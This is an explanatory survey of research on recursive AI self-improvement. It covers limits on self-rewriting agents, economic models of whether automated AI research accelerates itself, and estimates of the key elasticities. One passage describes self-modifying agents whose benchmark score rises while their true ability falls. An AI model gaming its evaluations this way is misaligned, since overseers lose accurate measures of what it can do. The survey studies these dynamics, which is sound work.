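A self-revising program also needs to be compared with a strong alternative. In an experiment in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, programs chose which questions to ask a teacher while learning a rule, and the mix of inputs changed partway through. After the change, a program that kept revising itself had learned enough to settle an average of 50 per cent of inputs, compared with 45 per cent for a search that started again from scratch and 9 per cent for a program that never changed. But a simple rule that always picked the most useful question for the current inputs did better than all three, and used fewer resources than self-revision.

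### The ceiling of a frozen model

Mathematical results limit what self-rewriting can achieve or guarantee, but none of them gives a numerical rate.

Bobadilla-Suarez assumes that any agent with frozen weights has a ceiling on how much it can improve. Raising the ceiling means changing the weights or the model's architecture, but a new scaffold can still make improvements possible below it. In one of his examples, an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check patches in later rounds that it couldn't check before.

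Nobody knows where this ceiling lies for any current model, and it is hard to estimate from a model's score with a basic scaffold. With the DGM's original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20 per cent. With the evolved scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50 per cent. The newer model therefore had room to gain at least 40 points, which could not be seen from its score with the original scaffold. On mathematics and science questions, by contrast, the model used in SICA did about as well alone as with any scaffold that SICA found.

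A stronger model may also make better use of the freedom to redesign its scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez cites an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach did better than two more structured methods with a strong model, but worse than both with a medium-strength one.

### No perfect test of improvement

Every self-improvement loop needs a way to decide which changes to keep. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no computer program can correctly decide, for every change, whether it is a true improvement.

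Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose a perfect gate exists, and the current agent scores 0. Now build a candidate that contains the gate's code, runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
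- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The gate fails in both cases, so no perfect gate exists. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and has at least two attainable levels, one better than the other. A gate that uses random coin flips and may be wrong up to a third of the time is also impossible. No search program can always find at least one improvement when a list of proposals contains one.

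A gate that accepts only proven improvements will reject some real ones, but it could still accept an endless series of others. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent an agent from improving, and it puts no limit on κ.

The systems above avoid the problem by limiting how long they test and how many proposals they consider. Under those limits, a gate can check every proposal and measure the limited score without error. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the limited score rises every time while the true score falls. For a coding agent, this could mean that each version passes one more benchmark problem but loses two abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover. This error doesn't average out, unlike the random verifier noise in a training step.

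### Keeping learning possible

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn from limited data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that learns to predict labels and can change the family of rules it chooses from. The paper calls a family learnable if some number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as its best, whatever distribution the data come from. It measures a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way.

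Suppose the agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points. If the agent has 50 examples and raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, it can match all 50 labels by degree 49, even if they came from coin tosses. With coin-toss labels, each change improves the agent's score on the examples without helping it predict the label of a new point.

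Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined capacity of all the versions the agent's self-modification rule could produce. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. For example, if each version hard-codes a single table of answers, it has almost no capacity, but all the tables the agent could reach can together fit any data.

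One proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it passes two gates. The change must improve the score on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep capacity below a cap that depends on the number of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed bound on error is proportional to the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a capacity of 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, while a capacity of 10,000 gives about 1, which guarantees nothing.

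This is a worst-case result for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. An agent that exceeds the cap loses the guarantee, but it may still learn well from ordinary data. The theorem relates error to the number of examples, and doesn't predict how quickly an agent will find better rules or what resources it will need to find them.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* sets a much looser limit. No computable rewriting of an agent's code, including the code that does the rewriting, lets the agent compute answers that it and everything it consults could not already compute. To compute more, it needs a new source of information that could not be computed from what it already had. The limit ignores time and memory, so an agent could become a million times faster without coming any closer to it. The paper states that neither this result nor its experiments establish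 a limit on the rate of self-improvement.

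## When capability speeds up the research that produces it

None of the code-rewriting agents trained a new language model. New models come from a research system of people, data centres and, increasingly, AI agents that write code and run experiments. If better AI makes this system more productive, each gain in capability helps produce the next one. Economists and modellers have tried to work out how strong this effect must be for progress to keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and computers stays fixed.

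### Ideas that get harder to find

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

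Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as technology improves, so steady growth requires a growing research staff. If λ is 1 and β is 2, for example, the staff must grow 6 per cent a year for technology to grow 3 per cent.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to AI. Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2, this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

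Self-sustaining acceleration here means that the growth rate of A rises as A rises, with human labour and computing power fixed. In Jones's equation this would require a negative β, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found the opposite.

### Adding up the loops

AI research has another loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can then help to find better algorithms. Three elasticities describe the two loops together:

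| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The percentage rise in the speed of discovery, dA/dt, when A rises by 1 per cent and AI capability stays the same |
| m | The percentage rise in AI capability when A rises by 1 per cent |
| h | The percentage rise in the speed of discovery when AI capability rises by 1 per cent |

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum over all loops. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

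s + m·h > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the speed of discovery divided by A. If A rises by 1 per cent, the speed of discovery has to rise by more than 1 per cent for the growth rate to go up.

Suppose s is 0.4, m is 0.5, and the first doubling of A takes a year whether h is 0.8 or 1.6. The table compares these two values of h.

| | h = 0.8 | h = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| s + m·h | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
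| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Third doubling | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 3.4 months |

AI speeds up research in both columns, but only the second column's speedup is large enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. If the elasticities in that column stayed constant, A would follow the power-law equation to infinity. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change, so an acceleration today may not last.

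The total could still be below 1 even if AI did all the research, and then Good's explosion would not follow. The total could also exceed 1 while people still did part of the work.

The condition has an advantage over most measures of curvature because it doesn't depend on the exponent of the capability scale. Replacing C with C² doubles m and halves h, so their product stays the same.

Algorithms can also accelerate without the rest of the economy noticing. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capability, which is skill at improving algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into research. For the growth rate of broad capability to rise as well, the condition needs an extra term:

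s + m·h + (percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability to A when A rises by 1 per cent) > 1

If that elasticity falls by 0.3 per cent for each one per cent rise in A, the total of 1.2 in the second column becomes 0.9. Algorithms would then improve at an increasing rate, while broad capability would improve at a decreasing rate. This could happen if AI became superhuman at optimising code but lacked the data to learn other practical skills. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

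### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the question in terms of one number, r, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all the research and that the stock of hardware never grows, so progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training data and scaffolds. The number r is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

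One toy model starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same computer can run two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

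Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, which means r is above 1. In the long run, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle scenario and 1.7 in the explosion scenario.

The value of r also follows from Jones's equation. If λ is 1, A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research effort. A therefore grows in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so r is 1/β. For other values of λ, the long-run return to research is λ/β.

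When AI does all the research, the number of researchers is the number of copies the hardware can run, which is proportional to A. Putting this into Jones's equation raises the exponent on A to 1 − β + λ. The exponent exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β, which again means r is above 1. Ord uses r for the exponent itself. Both definitions have a threshold of 1, but their values differ away from it. For example, when λ is 1, an r of 3 in Forethought's sense is about 1.67 in Ord's.

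If AI does only part of the research, an r above 1 isn't enough. In the earlier example, s is 0.4, so β is 0.6 and, with λ at 1, r is 1.67. But in the column where growth fizzles, a one per cent rise in A adds only 0.4 per cent to effective research effort. The product of r and this effort gain (0.4) has to exceed 1, and here it is 0.67.

Progress can be fast even when it eventually fizzles. In one Forethought example, which corresponds to an r of 0.7, the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth would take under 5.

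Ord points out that models of this kind describe a labour explosion, because they add copies of the same researcher, not more intelligent ones. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on increasing intelligence. Forethought counts an improvement in capability as a doubling if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This keeps the model to one number, but nobody knows how to measure this equivalence.

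### Loops through chips, data and money

Outside the toy model, hardware and data would grow too, partly because better AI brings in revenue to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) gives a general condition for self-sustaining acceleration when several inputs speed up each other's growth. As Cunningham and colleagues present it, the condition uses a square matrix of elasticities, which measure how much a one per cent rise in each accumulating input speeds up the accumulation of each of the others. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the whole network amplifies a rise, is above 1.

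Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.7 per cent and chip progress by 0.4 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in chip quality speeds up chip progress by 0.7 per cent and algorithmic progress by 0.4 per cent. If only one technology improved, its growth rate would fall over time, because 0.7 is less than 1. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of effects, and because it is greater than 1, the growth rate of the pair rises.

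Money can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues add three channels together:

| Channel | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI finds better algorithms | m·h/(1 − s) | 0.67 |
| Better AI pays for training compute and data | y·k | 0.21 |
| Better AI pays for research compute | m·y·e/(1 − s) | 0.20 |

Here y is the elasticity of income to AI capability, k is the elasticity of capability to training compute and data combined, and e is the elasticity of discovery to research compute. The example uses the earlier fizzling column, with y at 0.3, k at 0.7 and e at 0.8. The channels add up to 1.08, so a loop that would fizzle on algorithms alone becomes self-sustaining once the income pays for more equipment. The formula assumes that a 1 per cent rise in income speeds up the accumulation of compute and data by 1 per cent.

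The income can be the whole economy's or one AI company's. A company can buy more chips long before AI visibly affects GDP, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev reaches a similar threshold by a different route. His capability coordinate, x, is the average logarithm of the fall in the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks. Leaving out delays for the moment, he assumes

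dx/dt = b · f(x) · e^Φ(x)

where b is baseline research productivity, f(x) falls as the easy improvements run out, and e^Φ(x) is the factor by which AI's help multiplies progress. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x gives

d ln(speed)/dx = g − σ

The realised gain, g, is the slope of Φ. It measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. Frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly further improvements get harder. Progress speeds up as capability rises if g is larger than σ. Their ratio is the recursive reproduction number:

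R_AI = g/σ = χ·a/σ

Burtsev splits the realised gain into a, the gain if every useful AI contribution reached the next system, and χ, the share of that gain that gets through. Suppose a is 3, σ is 2 and χ is 0.5. R_AI is then 0.75. If the laboratory speeds up its reviews and tests so that χ rises to 0.8, R_AI rises to 1.2, although its AI is no better.

When χ is below 1, self-improvement is "lossy", in Nathan Lambert's term. Having people in the process doesn't necessarily make χ low, since they may check and integrate the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous process can have a low χ if most of its output fails evaluation.

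R_AI is called a "reproduction number" because it determines whether a small lead grows or shrinks. Suppose two research programmes are identical except that one is slightly ahead. The lead grows if R_AI is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. It shrinks because the leading programme has reached harder problems, and its better AI doesn't fully make up for the added difficulty.

The thresholds agree if x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Frontier hardening is then 1 − s and the realised gain is m·h. In the earlier example, the two columns have R_AI values of 0.67 and 1.33, which fall on either side of 1, as do their total elasticities of 0.8 and 1.2. If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to A, R_AI equals Forethought's r.

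### Why speed is a poor guide

Baseline productivity, b, multiplies the speed of progress but does not affect R_AI. More staff or computing power raises b, so it can speed up progress at every level of capability without changing whether gains amplify.

For example, suppose one programme cuts costs by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a σ of 0.6 and a g of 0.4. Ignoring delays, a small lead in that programme shrinks by about 18 per cent a year. Another programme with the same σ cuts costs by only about 10 per cent a year but has a g of 0.8, so a small lead in it grows by about 2 per cent a year. The slower programme's progress would still look ordinary for years.

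The clean separation is a feature of Burtsev's simplest model. In practice, more computing power might also let a laboratory test more of its AI's ideas, which would raise χ. Burtsev accepts that compute can change R_AI in this way.

His simulations show that little may happen at the threshold itself. He places AGI halfway to the limit of the current research paradigm and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. He lets χ rise from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves, makes further progress harder as AI approaches the limit, and changes only the value of a between scenarios.

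| a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even when feedback is far too weak to amplify, it brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. When a = 3, R_AI is above 1 only between about 11 and 30 per cent of the way to the limit, but the programme keeps the capability it gained. R_AI eventually falls below 1 in every scenario because σ grows without bound near the limit. A scientific breakthrough that moved the limit further away could start another burst.

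The dates themselves mean little. Burtsev chose the values of a for illustration and set the 24 years without feedback to match expert forecasts of AGI around 2050. Those experts presumably expected some help from AI in research, so using their date for a world without such help counts some of the feedback twice. This makes the other dates too early even if the experts were right.

### Laboratories that amplify together

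An improvement at one laboratory can raise productivity at others through published papers, shared software, access to the same models, or staff who change jobs. Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix. Its diagonal holds each laboratory's own reproduction number, and the other entries measure how much each laboratory's improvements help the others. The network amplifies improvements if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

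Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 and each passes on 0.25 to each of the others. An improvement worth 1 unit at the first laboratory returns 0.6 units there and 0.25 at each of the other two, or 1.1 in total. After another cycle the total is 1.21. No laboratory could sustain this growth by itself, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would conclude that all three were below the threshold.

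Burtsev compares an open network of this kind with a closed one, in which the leading laboratory has a reproduction number of exactly 1 and little passes between laboratories. The open network has 20 per cent less research effort and a slower cycle, but it reaches superintelligence 2.8 years after AGI, compared with 6.1 years for the closed one. He chose these strengths for illustration too. An improvement helps another laboratory only if that laboratory hasn't already found it, so real transfers may be much weaker among competitors working on the same ideas.

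### The time around the loop

A better model can't help with research until someone has trained, tested and deployed it. If this takes a time τ, the realised gain at any moment depends on how capable AI was τ earlier. Burtsev shows that a small lead then grows or shrinks at a continuous rate z that satisfies

z + vσ = vσ · R_AI · e^(−zτ)

where v is the current speed of progress. Dividing by vσ and letting v become very large makes the z on the left negligible, which leaves

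z = ln(R_AI)/τ

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the limit is ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 81 per cent a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, the lead multiplies by 1.5 every six months, or by 2.25 every year.

| vσ, per year | Growth of a lead with no delay | Growth with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% a year | 29% a year |
| 10 | 500% a year | 68% a year |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 81% a year |

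Making research ten times faster raises the growth rate of the lead from 29 to 68 per cent. Once research is that fast, shortening the cycle matters more, since halving it from six months to three would double the limit on the growth rate from 81 to 162 per cent. The limit applies to the lead that a small improvement creates, not to capability as a whole. It also assumes that R_AI stays at 1.5.

If the gain per cycle keeps rising, growth can be much faster. But capability can't reach infinity at a finite date (a vertical asymptote) unless the time each cycle takes, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Simple differential equations leave out the generation time. Ord expects it to reach a floor, which is the main reason he thinks a vertical asymptote is less likely than those equations suggest.

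Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, but doubling time can fall towards zero while generation time stays the same. If capability doubles in one six-month cycle, quadruples in the next and rises 16-fold in the one after, the average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 1.5. Only a falling generation time could produce an asymptote, so Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training) and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

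Forethought is more optimistic about getting around this obstacle. If a training run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times more efficient, they could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger system. If every run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. Researchers could also look for improvements that need no long training run, such as better scaffolds.

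Forethought also expects physical limits to end any explosion, so the two views differ mainly in how much capability might rise before then, which neither side can calculate.

Ord's own scenario begins with the steady exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards the time machines need, and the growth rate rises. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then slows as AI approaches some upper limit. An explosion can be dangerous without a singularity. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade of progress.

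### Bottlenecks

All of these conditions use the values of the elasticities at one moment. The strongest objections to a long acceleration are reasons the elasticities would fall as it continued.

#### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory has 100 times as much AI labour but the same computing power for experiments, its effective research effort depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. The table assumes that labour and computing power mattered equally at the start.

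| Relationship | Formula for effort | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | ½N + ½E | 50.5 times |
| Intermediate | √(N·E) | 10 times |
| Strong complements | 1/(½/N + ½/E) | 1.98 times |

N is AI labour and E is computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. In the intermediate case, a one per cent rise in labour always adds half a per cent to research effort, so a software explosion would require an r above 2 instead of 1. If labour and computing power are strong complements, no amount of labour could double research effort, so an explosion might still begin but would stop.

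Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If A doubles, the same hardware can train twice as many models of a given capability, so E effectively rises along with N. In the intermediate case, this would bring the required r back to 1. AI researchers might also design better experiments, catch bugs before running the experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.

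The reply depends on whether small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the hardware allows, better algorithms don't let them run more tests. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than discovering which of many new methods will work at scale.

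Cunningham and colleagues add evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. An extreme version is

capability = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes capability ten times higher, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until someone builds more hardware. An automated research system with fixed hardware could thus discover excellent algorithms that it had no means to use.

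Growing hardware may also explain that evidence. Laboratories expected to have more computing power every year, so they had a reason to look for algorithms that would work at larger scales. With fixed hardware, they would look for different ones. Hardware grew throughout the history of AI, so that history can't easily show how research would go without such growth. Forethought acknowledges that past researchers may have made the easy discoveries at each new scale, in which case returns would diminish faster once hardware stopped growing.

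#### Human judgement and uneven automation

If AI can't choose which research questions are worth pursuing, people have to keep doing it. Suppose researchers spend 10 per cent of their time on such choices and AI takes over everything else. As Forethought suggests in its reply to this objection, the researchers can then spend all their time on choices and make ten times as many. But research can't go more than ten times faster until AI learns to choose well or the laboratory hires more people.

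The same applies to different parts of a training system. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, a system's total compute is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If each process uses half the compute at first, improving that one until it needs no compute only doubles overall efficiency. When it is nine times as efficient as the other, improving it by another one per cent raises overall efficiency by only 0.1 per cent.

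They call the result a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room to improve. For instance, if a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its full speed, no improvement to that program can more than double its speed on that chip. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least where checking them requires training a large model with a new architecture. A spurt could therefore stall when further progress depends on new architectures, unless the faster models were also better at designing them.

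#### Harder ideas, crowding and data

Every condition above already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, 1 − s or σ, but these parameters might rise. AI agents may quickly use up the improvements they are good at finding, and Cunningham and colleagues note that many people have observed this informally. Forethought accepts that r must eventually reach zero, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do. But it sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above the first AI systems that can automate research. Humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and such systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up.

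Crowding also reduces returns. A million copies of one model may try many of the same ideas, which lowers λ. The long-run return to research is λ/β, so halving λ halves that return.

Better data probably explains part of what looks like algorithmic progress. Removing poor text from a training set gives a large benefit only once. Building new practice tasks can continue for longer, and AI might learn to do it. Labs are still working out how to build good ones.

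#### Buildings and power

Computing power can also limit what a laboratory can run without affecting R_AI. Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of AGI and that physical capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year. In his scenario where a is 3, the software takes about 12 years to advance from AGI to superintelligence. A laboratory that starts with twice the capacity it needs for AGI could not run the superintelligent software until about 16 years after AGI, while one that starts with eight times the capacity could run it as soon as it was ready.

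## Estimates from AI laboratories and research data

Nobody has directly measured the elasticities that determine whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself. Economists infer them from benchmark scores, the payrolls and computing bills of a few laboratories, and researchers' reports of their own productivity. The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

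### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI labour and computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the long-run percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency for each one per cent rise in research effort. When algorithmic progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1.

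The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for the last factor. Across models, multiplying training compute by 2.72 goes with a rise of about 6.5 points, and the estimate assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

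They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is (ln 4)/16, or about 0.087 per point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

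Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile this result is:

| Change | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| AI has only doubled staff productivity | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| AI inference is a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold a year | 0.43 |

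The result is most sensitive to the effect of capability on research effort. Different readings of the same fourfold gain give results from 0.19 to 1.13. The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising, so the current figure could be well above it. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say the link from capability to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part.

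The growth of algorithmic efficiency seems almost as important, since published estimates range from about threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold for the whole training process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold, which would make the product 0.92. However, the inputs also have to agree with the observed growth of the index. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, threefold algorithmic progress and a slope of 6.5 imply a gain of 17 ECI points a year, fairly close to the recent trend of 14. Tenfold progress would imply 25. Matching the trend would then require lowering the slope from 6.5 to 3.7, which reduces the product from 1.18 to 0.67.

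The last row of the table reflects OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the estimated return to research unless algorithmic progress speeds up to match. The figure of one-tenth is illustrative, because no laboratory has published what share of its research spending goes to inference.

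That share also gives a second way to estimate the middle factor. Earlier studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute imply that one ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, the effect on total effort is this percentage times inference's share of research spending. If that share is a fifth, one point would add only 3 to 6 per cent. Even at 30 per cent, inference would have to make up more than half of research spending for the effect to reach the threshold. The trade-off studies are from 2023, though, and current agents may gain much more from each extra point.

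### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated the return to research, which Forethought calls r, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates are above 1 in all three fields, with wide uncertainty.

They also tried a direct measure for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power after November 2022. With growth rates in natural logarithms, computing power grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They guessed that two-thirds of the research budget went on compute, so

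r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Both measures miss research done elsewhere. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from computer vision, such as the residual connections that language models now rely on, while counting only OpenAI's inputs leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have grown more slowly, in which case including them would raise r. They also had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume steady progress.

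Their estimates are for the case where labour and computing power grow together, but in a software explosion only AI labour grows. If each one per cent of extra labour adds a third of a per cent to research effort, r has to be divided by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden arrive at 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They begin with a measurement from computer vision and adjust it five times:

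| Starting point or adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds improve too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a measurement of r. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between toy experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5.

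The two teams disagree most about how much to reduce r for the loss of growth in experimental compute. Davidson and Houlden reduce it from 4 to 3, arguing that laboratories never could run more experiments at the size of their largest models as hardware grew, because those models grew too. Ho and Whitfill divide r by three. Using their divisor in the table would reduce r from 4 to 1.3, and the next adjustment would reduce it to 0.75, so this choice alone is enough to move r across the threshold.

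### Can labour replace compute?

The size of that correction depends on how easily laboratories can substitute labour for computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data contain 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

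They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The simplest regression is

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

This gives a σ of 2.58. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, so it adds the logarithm of training compute to the right-hand side. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If labour and compute mattered equally at the start, 100 times as much labour would multiply research effort by about 35 with a σ of 2.58 and leave it unchanged with a σ of zero.

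Both results come from the same price history. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as firms do when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which is how firms behave when they can't do without an input.

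The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, but estimating the second version requires that number to vary. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio of research to training compute would not affect the estimate of σ if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

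Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that newer evidence rules out the strictest bottlenecks, because AI labour has already roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. Compute could still become a bottleneck later. Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so its experience doesn't isolate the effect of labour.

### Years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden use their estimate of r to simulate what would happen after AI takes over all of the research at a company. They assume that 30 AI systems, each as able as a human researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, replace every person. Hardware stays fixed, and humans never pause the work for safety checks. The simulations draw four numbers at random:

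| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at recent rates, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in speed when parallel labour doubles, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Before automation, software doubles every three months. With the median speed-up, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one. Initially, each doubling takes 3 per cent less time than the last with the median inputs, 14 per cent less if r is 3.6, and 37 per cent more if r is 0.4. As software approaches its limits, r falls towards zero.

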